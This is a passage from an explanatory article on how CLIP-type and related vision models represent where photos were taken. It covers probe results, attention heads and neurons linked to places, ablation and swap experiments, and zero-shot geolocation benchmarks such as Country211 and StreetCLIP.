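CLIP and DINOv2 learned from different pictures, which could explain part of the difference between them. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP-type models with the same architecture on the same number of image-caption pairs, but used only pairs with English captions for some models and pairs from the whole world for others. Probes trained on a few photos per location identified countries and regions significantly better from the image embeddings of the globally trained models. The advantage remained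 when the researchers translated all the foreign captions into English, so it did not depend on learning foreign words. The English-only models sometimes mistook the Milad Tower in Iran for the CN Tower in Canada.

A fairer test of captions therefore compares models that learned from the same pictures. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) introduced the Web-SSL models, which use images from the MetaCLIP collection but ignore the captions. Locatelli and colleagues compared them with the MetaCLIP models on the landmark photos:

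| Model | Training task | Parameters | Training examples | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-base | match captions | 87 million | 12.8 billion | 0.53 |
| MetaCLIP-large | match captions | 300 million | 12.8 billion | 0.70 |
| MetaCLIP-huge | match captions | 600 million | 12.8 billion | 0.73 |
| Web-SSL DINO | match altered images | 300 million | 2 billion | 0.26 |
| Web-SSL DINO | match altered images | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.39 |
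| Web-SSL DINO | match altered images | 7 billion | 8 billion | 0.56 |
| Web-SSL MAE | fill in patches | 300 million | 2 billion | 0.11 |
| Web-SSL MAE | fill in patches | 1 billion | 2 billion | 0.14 |

(The example counts include repeats of the same picture.)

At 300 million parameters, the MetaCLIP model, which learned from captions, scored 0.70, and the better of the two models without captions scored 0.26. Captions may not explain the whole gap, because the MetaCLIP model also trained on more than six times as many examples. The comparison with the largest Web-SSL model is more convincing. MetaCLIP-huge beat it with less than a tenth of the parameters, and the Web-SSL model used about seven times as much computation, by a rough estimate that multiplies parameters by examples and leaves out MetaCLIP's text encoder. It would be hard to explain MetaCLIP's lead by longer training alone.

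### Could the models have memorized the photos?

YFCC100M is older than all of these models, and CLIP trained on some of its photos. A text-trained model might therefore have memorized the caption of a particular test photo, while an image-only model trained without captions. Locatelli and colleagues removed the photos whose captions contained coordinates (17 of about 200,000) or a country's name (17,634) and ran the probes again. The scores barely changed, and the largest drop was 0.025.

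This rules out the simplest kind of memorization, but the filter left captions that name only a city, so a model could still have seen a test photo with the caption "Sunday in Lisbon". If a test photo shows a famous landmark, the model may also have seen thousands of other photos of the same landmark. The distinction between memorizing and learning geography is unclear for landmarks, because recognizing the Eiffel Tower is a legitimate way to locate a photo.

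The researchers also tested whether the models could learn to name the country of a landmark. They retrained five models on part of a set of 3,992 photos from 51 countries and tested them on a tenth of the set. The set had at most one photo of each landmark, so no test landmark appeared in the retraining photos, though a model could have seen it in its original training. CLIP-large named the right country for 36% of the test photos, DINOv2-giant for 32%, DINOv2-large for 29%, ViT-large for 23% and ViT-MAE-large for 15%. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

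The models rank in the same order as in the probe scores, which suggests the probes measure something useful. But the test set had only about 400 photos, so CLIP-large's lead over DINOv2-giant is roughly 16 photos and could be due to chance. DINOv2-giant is also about three times as large as CLIP-large. CLIP-large's leads over ViT-large and ViT-MAE-large, which are about its own size, are much more reliable.

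### Features for Brazil and Germany

Probes measure how much location information a model contains, but not whether it links a flag and a street from the same country. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) looked for such links in a CLIP vision transformer and in DINOv2. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 possible features on activations from CLIP's second-to-last layer and inspected the images that activated individual features.

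One feature responded to Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the wavy pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach. It did not respond to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another responded to the Brandenburg Gate, the German national team's uniforms and Oktoberfest, but not to the Belgian flag, which has the same three colors. A third responded to American symbols, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV. These features resemble the region neurons in RN50x4, although they come from a different network and were found with a different method.

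The researchers then searched DINOv2 for a Brazil feature. The best match they reported responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most showed lamps. They found no comparable country features in DINOv2 and concluded that language supervision had produced the ones in CLIP.

This evidence comes from examples that people picked and inspected. Stevens and colleagues did not count how many countries have a feature in CLIP, or measure how often the Brazil feature misses Brazilian photos. They trained their autoencoders on ImageNet, which may contain too few Brazilian scenes for DINOv2's autoencoder to form a country feature. CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different pictures. Switching off other features, such as one for blue feathers, changed how a bird was classified from CLIP's activations, but the researchers reported no such test for the country features.

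Although the search failed, the probes found a good deal of geographic information in DINOv2's representations of street photos. DINOv2 may have separate features for a paving pattern and a style of balcony, with nothing connecting either to a flag. A probe can add up such clues because it is trained with the photos' coordinates.

Locatelli and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. They compared the weights that the probes assigned to the same activations for different groups of photos. In CLIP-large, the weights had an average correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.59 for longitude, compared with about 0.3 for both in DINOv2-giant. Activations that help separate northern from southern streets are thus more likely to do the same for photos of food in CLIP than in DINOv2. However, one version of Gemma 3, a VLM from Google that was also trained on text, had correlations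 of only about 0.2.

### Is language necessary?

A model can learn some geography without language. Web-SSL DINO-7B was trained without captions, yet it beats CLIP-base on average and reaches 0.69 on streets. Presumably it places similar buildings, plants and road markings close together, and many of these are found mostly in one part of the world. It cannot learn from pictures alone that a certain group of them shows a place called Brazil.

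Language makes learning geography far more efficient. On the landmark photos, MetaCLIP-base came within 0.03 of the image-only Web-SSL DINO-7B with about an eightieth of the parameters. The image-only models improved with every increase in size, and Locatelli and colleagues expect that further development may continue to narrow the gap. Their results do not establish whether it would close or what that would require.

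Image-only training may even pick up clues that captions leave out. *VidTAG* (2026), a system that locates videos, combines CLIP with DINOv2, which is trained on images alone. Replacing DINOv2 with SigLIP, a newer model of the CLIP type, made the results worse, even though the combined embeddings were of similar size. Captions rarely mention the curb or the shape of a lamppost, so training a model only to match images with captions does less to make it represent them.

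These comparisons all change the whole training task, so they cannot isolate the effect of place names. A more direct test would train two CLIP models on the same image-caption pairs, but with every place name deleted from one model's captions. If place names in captions teach geography, that model should learn much less of it but still recognize hotels. It might still learn some geography from words such as "blizzard" and "Vegemite", which would remain in its captions.

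## Is location held in single neurons, and does changing them change the answer?

A linear probe can estimate a photo's rough latitude and longitude from CLIP's activations. That result doesn't show which components hold the information, or whether CLIP uses it when matching a photo to a country name. The evidence suggests that location is spread over many components, although some attention heads seem to specialize in it. Researchers have tested the effect of changing such components, but mostly in models that generate text, or while measuring something other than geolocation.

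### Splitting CLIP's output among its attention heads

Gandelsman and colleagues wrote the image embedding of a CLIP vision transformer as the sum of what its layers add to the running representation:

embedding = P·z₀ + Σ P·(attention output) + Σ P·(MLP output)

Here z₀ is the starting value of the extra token that represents the whole image, P is the matrix that turns the token's final state into an embedding, and each sum runs over all the layers. An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so each head adds its own part to the embedding. One can compare that part with a sentence's embedding, just as one compares the whole image's embedding. Suppose three heads contribute 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2 to a photo's match with "a photo taken in Japan", and everything else contributes nothing. The total is 0.5, and the first head is the main reason the photo matches Japan.

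The sum covers only direct contributions, not effects that pass through later layers. Most of the direct contributions come from the last four attention layers, so the researchers concentrated on the 64 heads in those layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L-14. To find out what each head does, they developed an algorithm called TextSpan, which works as follows:

1. Run many images through the model and record the head's contribution for each one.
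2. Take a pool of 3,498 image descriptions written by ChatGPT, and calculate how well each description matches each contribution.
3. Select the description whose match varies most from image to image.
4. Remove that description's direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, then return to step 3.

TextSpan selects the description whose match varies most across images, because a description that matches every image equally well doesn't show what the head distinguishes. The removal in step 4 prevents it from selecting the same idea again in other words. For example, suppose a head's contributions to four photos are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "Japan" at (1, 0), "Kyoto" at (0.8, 0.6) and "winter" at (0, 1). The variances of the matches are 9 for Japan, 6.1 for Kyoto and 1 for winter, so TextSpan selects Japan. It then removes the first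 coordinate, which reduces Kyoto to (0, 0.6) and its variance to 0.36. Winter still has a variance of 1, so TextSpan selects it next.

The researchers kept only the part of each head's contribution that 60 selected descriptions could express, and replaced the contributions of the rest of the model with averages. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.25% to 72.77%, so the descriptions capture most of what these heads contribute to naming objects. The researchers did not run the same check for naming places.

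### Heads for places and heads for scenes

The best-known location head is L21.H11, head 11 in layer 21, which Gandelsman and colleagues labeled "Geo-locations". The table compares its top five descriptions, in shortened form, with those of four other heads:

| Head | Top five descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| L21.H11 | Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro; Cyprus; Seoul | Named places |
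| L21.H1 | Southeastern US; Netherlands; Brazil; Australian bush; English countryside | Named places |
| L22.H13 | Thailand; Netherlands; southeastern US; Australian bush; Spain | Named places |
| L21.H14 | Beijing; cheerful adolescents; Ecuador; dreamy haze; Greek islands | Mixed |
| L22.H2 | Urban park; cozy home interior; subway station; street scene; boating on a lake | Types of scene |

The researchers labeled L22.H2 "Locations", but its descriptions do not name specific places. A subway station could be in Seoul or New York, so a head that recognizes subway stations may not help tell the two cities apart.

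L21.H11 is not the only head involved in geography. The researchers also call L22.H13 a geolocation head, as does *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024). On a photo of the Eiffel Tower, the head's strongest description was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches showing the tower contributed most to that match.

A region neuron's activation is a single number, so it can only indicate more or less of something, such as Japan. A location head contributes a list of numbers, which can point toward Seoul for one photo and Rio de Janeiro for another. One head can therefore help distinguish many places, and CLIP would not need a separate head for each country.

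The labels also depend on the pool of descriptions. A head that responds to dry, rocky landscapes might get the label "Photo captured in the Arizona desert" because the pool contains no better match. Testing L21.H11 on deserts in several countries would show whether it responds to Arizona specifically or to deserts in general.

In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) found that in CLIP and five other image models, several components often encode the same property, and one component can encode several. They therefore score every component on every property instead of assigning each a single role. Their "location" property consists of sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh, so it too describes scenes rather than places on a map.

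### What about neurons in these transformers?

The neurons of a vision transformer are in its MLP blocks. Replacing the direct contributions of all these blocks with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1 to 3 points in the three transformers that Gandelsman and colleagues tested. This small drop does not necessarily mean that single neurons in CLIP, including region neurons, are unimportant.

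The experiment does not support that conclusion. ImageNet tests whether a model can name objects, and a model can recognize a dog without representing where the photo was taken. The 2021 region neurons were also in a ResNet, which has no MLP blocks of this kind. Those neurons sit just before the final embedding, so they may affect the output much more directly.

Even in transformers, neurons matter through their effects on later layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured how much a neuron contributes to the embedding through later attention heads. When they replaced these contributions with their averages for all the neurons in layer 9 of OpenAI's ViT-B-32, ImageNet accuracy dropped to 29.6%. A single neuron's effect was significant in fewer than 2% of images.

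Averaging the same neurons' activations in the ordinary way left accuracy at 52.3%, although this also removes their influence on the later heads. The researchers attribute this result to self-repair, in which later parts of a network partly make up for a missing component. They also found that many neurons encode the same concept, so switching off one reveals little. If CLIP still recognized Japan after losing its only obvious Japan neuron, that neuron might normally have contributed a good deal.

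### How many dimensions does a probe need?

Locatelli and colleagues approached the question of where location sits from another direction. They ranked the dimensions of each model's representation by the size of their weights in a probe for latitude and longitude. Then they fitted new probes that used only the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. (A dimension is one of the numbers in the running representation. It is not quite the same as a neuron, because many heads and MLP neurons can add to it.)

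In the five models the researchers tested, including CLIP-large and DINOv2-giant, about 40% of the dimensions were enough for nearly the best score. That is about 300 of the 768 dimensions they list for CLIP-large. In the two Qwen2.5-VL models, which write text, the top 10% of dimensions gave 90% of the best score. The researchers conclude that geographic information is concentrated in a small part of the representation.

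The ranking seems stable. When the researchers repeated the analysis of landmark photos for CLIP-large with different random seeds, the top halves of the rankings overlapped by about 0.7, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and two random halves would score about 0.33. But "concentrated" may be too strong a word for 40% of dimensions. They give no score for a random 40%, which might also do well if many dimensions carry overlapping information.

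A probe can succeed even if no single dimension looks geographic. Suppose 100 dimensions each contain a faint trace of latitude and independent noise, so that each one alone gives an R² of only 0.01. Averaging all 100 cancels most of the noise and gives an R² of about 0.5. But any 40 would reach only 0.29, so location in the real models must be either less evenly spread than in this example or partly duplicated.

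The 40% is consistent with the finding that about 4% of the neurons in RN50x4 are regional, because the two figures measure different things. A region neuron responds mainly to one part of the world, while a dimension can help a probe even if it mostly represents snow, car types or roof shapes. The neuron that responds to cold and weakly to the Arctic would not count as regional under a strict definition, but it would still help estimate latitude. The figures also come from different networks. They are compatible with a model that has a few specialized units and many more that carry some geographic information as a by-product.

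### Information that a model contains and information that it uses

Information is decodable if a probe can extract it from a model's activations. It is causally used if changing it changes the model's answer.

Locatelli and colleagues found that when Gemma 3 received only an image, the probe's score declined through the later layers and in some cases fell below zero. A prompt asking for the latitude and longitude largely prevented this. In a Qwen2.5-VL model, the same prompt raised the R² on landmark photos to as much as 0.88. The models apparently keep location information in their later layers mainly when a task requires it.

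When CLIP is used on its own with country names as labels, only information that affects the match between image and text can help, but new layers trained on CLIP's embedding can learn to use anything the embedding contains.

### Moving a pyramid to Rome

Locatelli and colleagues tested whether their selected dimensions affect what Qwen2.5-VL-3B writes. They took the activations for a source image in an early layer, replaced the top-ranked dimensions with their values for a target image, and ran the rest of the model. Ideally, the description would still name the source landmark but give the target's location.

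In their main example, the source was the Step Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt and the target was the Trevi Fountain. After they replaced 50% of the dimensions, the model generated "The image depicts the Step Pyramid, Rome, Italy".

This result was unusual. The researchers tested 208 pairs of well-known landmarks in different countries and repeated the test with randomly chosen dimensions. Each cell below gives the result for the selected dimensions first and for random ones second:

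| Dimensions replaced | New location given | Old name kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% / 0% | 73% / 76% | 1% / 0% |
| 50% | 12% / 2% | 33% / 41% | 2% / 1% |
| 60% | 78% / 41% | 12% / 20% | 11% / 6% |
| 70% | 93% / 83% | 5% / 10% | 4% / 7% |
| 100% | 97% / 97% | 3% / 3% | 3% / 3% |

The swap succeeded for only 2% of pairs at the setting used for the pyramid. At the best setting, it succeeded for 11%, or about 23 pairs, compared with about 15 for the best random setting.

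The column for new locations is misleading on its own. When all the dimensions were replaced, the model nearly always gave the target's location, presumably because it was describing the target image. A better comparison is between swaps that do similar damage to the landmark's name. Replacing 60% of the dimensions by rank preserved the name in 12% of cases and changed the location in 78%. Replacing a random 70% preserved the name in 10% and changed the location in 83%. By this comparison, the selected dimensions strongly influence the whole description, but do not clearly have a special influence on location.

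Results were also erratic across individual examples. Replacing 40% of the dimensions moved Cologne Cathedral to Paris but did not move the Eiffel Tower to Cologne. When St. Peter's Basilica was the target, it replaced the source landmark completely. Other swaps produced places that do not exist, such as the "Taji Palace, Rome, Italy", and longer descriptions tended to become repetitive or mix the two places. The scoring required exact name matches, so a correct but misspelled name counted as a failure, and the true success rates may be somewhat higher.

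### Switching off neurons linked to a culture

*Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues) provides stronger causal evidence, from three VLMs and 25 cultures. The researchers used multiple-choice questions about photos of things such as local food, clothing and landmarks. Each question is assigned to a country and language pair, and they merged some of these pairs, such as all the Indian ones. They used English translations throughout to avoid mistaking language-sensitive neurons for culture-sensitive ones.

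They recorded how often each neuron was active for each culture on half of the questions. Their preferred method ranks neurons by the gap between their activation rate for the culture that activates them most often and their rate for the runner-up. If a neuron is active for 30% of the tokens in Indian questions and 12% of those in the runner-up's, its score for India is 18 points. They then switched off the top 1% of neurons for one culture, which is thousands of neurons in models of this size, and tested the model on the other half of the questions.

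| Model | Accuracy, own culture | Accuracy, other cultures | Answers changed, own culture | Answers changed, other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −5.5 points | −0.6 | 12.6% | 4.3% |
| Pangea-7B | −4.3 points | −0.7 | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −1.4 points | −0.6 | 9.6% | 7.6% |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, switching off 1% of neurons at random lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the loss depends on which neurons are switched off. A loss of 5.5 points is modest for a model whose accuracy was about 60%. With roughly 200 test questions per culture, it amounts to about 11 more wrong answers, so the result for any single culture is noisy, but the average over 25 cultures is more reliable. Switching off neurons for one culture sometimes affected another, as when switching off those for Egypt also considerably lowered accuracy on one of the two sets of Ethiopian questions.

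LLaVA was much harder to affect selectively. Changing neurons chosen another way reduced its accuracy by 4.4 points on the matching culture and by the same amount on the others. LLaVA may use more of the same neurons for different cultures, or these methods may fail to find the right ones.

All of these neurons are in the language decoder, the part of a VLM that processes the text and the encoded image and writes the answer. The researchers did not switch off anything in the image encoders, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about CLIP. It also tests a different ability from locating photos, since a model can fail to name an Indian sweet and still recognize that a photo was taken in India.

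### Switching off heads in CLIP

Gandelsman and colleagues removed location heads from CLIP to improve its classification of birds. They used Waterbirds, a set of artificial images that place water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often relies on the background and mistakes a land bird in front of water for a water bird. The researchers replaced the direct contributions of all the heads they had labeled as related to geolocation or image location with their average values. In ViT-L-14, this raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads raised it to 57.7% in the best of five attempts.

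These heads therefore influence CLIP's answers. But the experiment removed heads for places and heads for scenes together, and the misleading cue was whether the background showed water or land, so heads such as L22.H2 could account for the whole improvement.

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, came closer to testing geolocation. They had ChatGPT label each late attention head according to its top five TextSpan descriptions, and three language models judged whether each description fit the label. Then they switched off all the heads whose five descriptions fit, whatever the label, and compared the result with switching off heads that had at most one fitting description. One of their tests was Country211, in which a model chooses a photo's country from 211 options. These are the results for OpenAI's ViT-L-14:

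| Test | Intact model | Without consistent heads | Without inconsistent heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country211 | 31.9% | 23.2% | 30.6% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 93.1% | 90.8% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 78.3% | 75.7% | 77.6% |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photos) | 70.4% | 68.2% | 69.2% |

Without the consistent heads, the model lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on countries but at most a few percent on the other tests. This suggests that naming countries relies especially on specialized heads, though not necessarily on location heads, since the experiment also removed heads for animals, people and other subjects.

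Country211 may also be more sensitive to any damage, because many countries look alike and a small change can alter the model's answer. The results for OpenAI's smaller ViT-B-16 fit this explanation. Without its consistent heads, its accuracy fell by about half on both Country211 (from 22.8% to 10.7%) and ImageNet-A (from 49.9% to 25.5%).

### The experiment that would settle it

A brief literature search turned up no experiment that switches off region neurons in CLIP and measures how well it locates photos.

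*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a similar test in Mistral-7B, a language model that processes only text. The study searched for attention heads that help to produce country names, reversed the sign of their contributions, and tested the model on trivia questions. With eight heads reversed, about 0.8% of the total, performance dropped noticeably on questions whose answer was a country and declined more gradually on others. Reversing random heads had no significant effect. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler method harmed performance on both kinds of question equally, so those heads were important to the model but not specific to countries.

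The corresponding experiment in CLIP could go like this:

1. Choose region neurons in RN50x4 and location heads in a vision transformer, using one set of photos, and keep a separate set for testing.
2. Replace the activations of a single neuron, such as the one for Japan, with their average. Then do the same for all the neurons connected with Japan, and finally for all the region neurons, because neurons with similar roles may make up for each other.
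3. Measure how often the model names the right country, separately for Japan and for other countries. Use ordinary street photos as well as flags and maps, since a neuron could matter for flags and hardly at all for streets.
4. Test object recognition too, and repeat everything with equally active neurons or heads chosen at random.
5. Raise the Japan neuron's activation on photos from elsewhere, and see whether the model's guesses move toward Japan.

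The random comparison is essential because removing parts of a model can improve it. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that switching off a single attention head raised CLIP's score at matching images and texts by up to 1.2%.

If removing the Japan neurons harmed answers about Japan but not about Brazil or dogs, CLIP would be using them to recognize Japan. If accuracy hardly changed even after removing all region neurons, CLIP could recognize countries from other information. A new probe trained on the altered model's embeddings could then measure how much location information remained. RN50x4 is a good model to start with because its region neurons are so close to the output that few later steps could compensate for their loss.

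## How well does CLIP locate photos from prompts alone?

Without further training, CLIP can guess where a photo was taken. As in any zero-shot prediction, the user writes a prompt for each candidate place, such as "a photo taken in Portugal", and CLIP picks the prompt with the highest cosine similarity to the photo. This works far better than chance for countries but poorly for cities.

### From similarities to probabilities

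Suppose a photo of a tiled house front has a similarity of 0.24 with the sentence for Portugal, 0.22 with the one for Spain and 0.19 with the one for Brazil. (These numbers are invented.) The differences look tiny, but CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100, a factor it learned in training, before converting them into probabilities:

P(place i) = exp(100 · sᵢ) / Σ exp(100 · sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity for place i, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The scores become 24, 22 and 19. Only the differences between them matter, so we can subtract 24 from each to get 0, −2 and −5. Their exponentials are 1, 0.135 and 0.007, which add up to 1.142. Dividing each exponential by that total gives about 88% for Portugal, 12% for Spain and 1% for Brazil.

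The 88% describes how Portugal compares with the two other candidates, not the chance that the photo comes from Portugal. If the user adds Macau, a former Portuguese colony, and its sentence has a similarity of 0.25, Macau gets 70% and Portugal falls to 26%, even though the photo's similarity to the Portugal sentence is unchanged. A photo of a blank wall would also get probabilities that add up to 100%.

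The percentages also depend on the multiplier. With 50 instead of 100, the countries would stay in the same order, but Portugal would get only 69%. To find out how often an 88% guess is right, one would have to collect many photos with that score and count the correct guesses.

### What OpenAI measured in 2021

Radford and colleagues built the Country211 test from photos in YFCC100M. They found 211 countries and territories that each had at least 300 photos with GPS coordinates, and sampled 200 photos from each for training and 100 for testing. (OpenAI's *The Country211 Dataset* divides the 200 into 150 for training and 50 for validation.) The test set has 21,100 photos, and random guessing would be right about 0.5% of the time.

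They tested CLIP both with prompts and with a linear probe, here a classifier that they trained on the labeled photos to choose among the 211 countries:

| Image encoder | Prompts | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 32.7% | 42.9% |

The best probe score was 46.4%, from a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images. RN50x4, the network with the well-studied region neurons, scored 30.3%. The best model outside the CLIP family scored 23.7%, below the smallest CLIP model's 25.3%. Radford and colleagues also tested a model with the same training data and type of image encoder as the smallest CLIP model, but trained to write captions rather than match them to images. It scored 19.0%.

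In both rows of the table, the probe is about 10 points ahead of the prompts. So the image encoder extracts information about countries that comparing images with country names does not fully use. But the probe may also have learned things specific to Flickr. Some countries had little more than 300 photos to choose from, and the researchers do not mention keeping each photographer's pictures out of both the training and the test set at once. If a tourist's photos of one trip to a small island ended up in both, the probe could have recognized the trip.

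A score of 32.7% is also hard to translate into everyday use, because Country211 gives a small territory as much weight as the United States, includes photos of food and pets, and treats Sweden and Brazil as equally wrong guesses for a photo of Norway. For many of the misses, the right country is still high on the model's list. In *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), the small ViT-B/32 ranked the right country first for 20.2% of the photos and in its top five for 44.5%.

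Larger models of the same type have improved on the 2021 results. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) reports 43.1% on Country211 from prompts alone, using a model with 18 billion parameters. That is about the same as the probe's result with OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

Radford and colleagues also tested CLIP on the 237 IM2GPS photos, but without prompts. They embedded a million reference photos with known coordinates and gave each test photo the location of the reference photo with the closest embedding. This placed 13.9% of the photos within 1 km, 32.9% within 25 km, 43.0% within 200 km, 62.0% within 750 km and 79.3% within 2,500 km. CLIP did better than PlaNet at every distance without being trained for the task. It did worse than the best specialized system of the time, which placed 51.9% within 200 km.

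### StreetCLIP

CLIP's original captions mention places only when the person who wrote them happened to. Haas, Alberti and Skreta (2023), in *Learning Generalized Zero-Shot Learners for Open-Domain Image Geolocalization*, asked whether CLIP would improve if every caption named the location. They called the resulting model StreetCLIP and trained it as follows:

1. They obtained 275,000 coordinates from the company behind GeoGuessr and collected four Street View images at each, which together cover the full circle. This gave them 1.1 million images from 101 countries.
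2. They used a public map service to look up the town, region and country for each coordinate.
3. They inserted the three names into a fixed sentence that begins "A Street View photo close to the town of", so nobody had to write captions by hand.
4. They took OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for larger images and continued its training on these images and captions with CLIP's usual objective.

StreetCLIP still has an image encoder and a text encoder, so it can compare a photo with any sentence, including one that names a country missing from its training data. A classifier with one output per country would have no output for that country. During training, StreetCLIP matches photos to captions, and the captions in each batch are the possible answers. These change with every batch, so the model cannot simply learn a fixed set of categories. Because captions from the same country share some words, the model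 can also learn similar embeddings for towns in one country.

The researchers tested StreetCLIP with a list of 193 countries, some of which, such as Egypt and Vietnam, are not in their list of training countries. They did not report accuracy separately for those countries, so it is unclear how well the model handles them. They also did not test whether StreetCLIP still recognizes things other than places as well as CLIP does.

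Each batch held 32 images, compared with 32,768 in CLIP's original training. If each batch was a random sample and the countries were about equally common, only about a quarter of the images shared a batch with another image from the same country. The model could therefore usually find the right caption by recognizing the country, and distinguishing between two Portuguese towns would rarely have helped.

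StreetCLIP first chooses a country for the photo, using the prompt "A Street View photo in" followed by each country's name. It then compares the photo with similar sentences for that country's 30 most populous cities and returns the coordinates of the best match. For the United States, Haas and colleagues replaced the country with its states and used 30 cities per state. They call the two-step method "hierarchical linear probing", although it involves no trained probe. Choosing the country first is faster than comparing the photo with every city in the world, and it avoids confusing London in Britain with London in Canada. But if the first step picks the wrong country, the second cannot correct it.

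They tested plain CLIP with the same two steps. The table also includes OpenAI's nearest-neighbor result and TransLocator, a specialized system from 2022 that learned from more than four million Flickr photos:

| Test photos | Method | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM2GPS | CLIP, nearest neighbor | 32.9% | 43.0% | 62.0% | 79.3% |
| IM2GPS | CLIP, prompts | 27.0% | 42.2% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
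| IM2GPS | StreetCLIP, prompts | 28.3% | 45.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |
| IM2GPS | TransLocator | 48.1% | 64.6% | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| IM2GPS3k | CLIP, prompts | 19.5% | 34.0% | 60.0% | 78.1% |
| IM2GPS3k | StreetCLIP, prompts | 22.4% | 37.4% | 61.3% | 80.4% |
| IM2GPS3k | TransLocator | 31.1% | 46.7% | 58.9% | 80.1% |

The extra training improved every score, by between 1.3 and 3.4 points. On the 237 IM2GPS photos, 1.3 points is only three photos. The gains on IM2GPS3k are more reliable, because 1.3 points there is about 39 photos and 3.4 points is about 100.

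StreetCLIP beat TransLocator in three of the eight comparisons, all at 750 or 2,500 km. Plain CLIP, given only a list of place names, had already beaten TransLocator in two of those three, which is probably the more surprising result. Most of StreetCLIP's success in these comparisons therefore comes from CLIP's original training.

Prompts did much better than nearest neighbors at locating photos within 750 km, presumably because a country's name draws on everything CLIP learned from captions that mention it, while a single similar-looking photo may come from anywhere. Nearest neighbors did better within 25 km, since a reference photo of the same building gives its exact location.

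IM2GPS3k shares some photos with YFCC100M, although Haas and colleagues chose it partly because they believed that the two did not overlap. The shared photos could have raised the scores of both CLIP and StreetCLIP, but should matter less for the difference between those scores.

Other researchers have since used StreetCLIP's approach, and Haas and colleagues added climate and other information to the captions when they trained PIGEON.

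### The list of candidates

CLIP can only choose from the categories it is given, which Radford and colleagues list among its limitations. For instance, StreetCLIP can only return the center of one of its listed cities, so it cannot place a photo of a village within 25 km of its true location if the nearest listed city is 100 km away. Haas and colleagues give this as one likely reason for the weak results at short distances. They also point out that their list contains no landmarks, which are common in the test photos, and that CLIP's text encoder has no separate vocabulary entry for many cities because their names are rare in ordinary text.

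A shorter list of countries makes the task much easier. One example in geolocal's *Model Card for StreetCLIP*, the page that accompanies the published model, lists seven Asian countries, rather than 193, for a photo of Nagasaki. To choose those seven, the user must already know that the photo is from East or Southeast Asia.

### The wording of the prompts

Different sentences about the same place have different embeddings, so the wording can change the answer. On ImageNet, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points by writing "a photo of a" before each label, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences per category. Part of the benefit comes from clarifying ambiguous words, and place names can be ambiguous too. StreetCLIP's candidates include both Georgia the country and Georgia the US state, and only the words "United States" tell them apart.

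In extreme cases, prompt wording determines whether a model works at all. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026) describes a CLIP-type model whose average accuracy on three datasets (dishes, birds and flowers) rose from 3.26% to 42.11% when the researchers replaced prompts like "food : pizza" with ordinary photo captions. That test was not about places, and changing "a photo taken in Japan" to "a street scene in Japan" would probably matter much less.

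Published Country211 scores for the same model also vary. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, Radford and colleagues reported 32.7%, Madasu and colleagues 31.9% and *MIEB* (2025) 29.1%. For ViT-B/32, *MIEB* reported 16.0% and *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* 20.2%. Different prompts and other differences in how the researchers ran the tests may explain some of this variation. A gap of two or three points between models tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

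### Neighboring countries

Prompts are particularly unreliable for distinguishing countries that look alike. Syukron, Ekaputra and Widhianingsih (2026), in *GeoSEAN*, collected 4,850 photos from 11 Southeast Asian countries and tested OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on a fifth of them. They wrote five sentences per country, such as "a road scene in [country]", and averaged the embeddings. CLIP chose the right country for 62.45% of the photos, versus about 9% for random guessing. A small neural network trained on the same CLIP embeddings, with CLIP itself unchanged, reached 85.91%.

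The large gap suggests that CLIP's embeddings separate these countries much better than the prompts do. But the dataset probably exaggerates the gap. Most of the photos of Thailand, Singapore and Malaysia came from a GeoGuessr-style collection, while those of Brunei and Timor-Leste came entirely from Google Images and other street-level imagery. A trained classifier can learn what images from each source look like and use this to rule out countries, but CLIP can't do this with prompts that mention only the country.

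Even the trained classifier placed 11% of the Malaysian photos in Singapore, and 10% of the Cambodian and 9% of the Indonesian photos in Thailand. Syukron and colleagues attribute these errors to similar shopfronts, vegetation, traffic and signs. They did not publish this breakdown for the prompts, so it is not known whether CLIP alone confuses the same pairs.

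## How does PIGEON turn CLIP into a worldwide photo locator?

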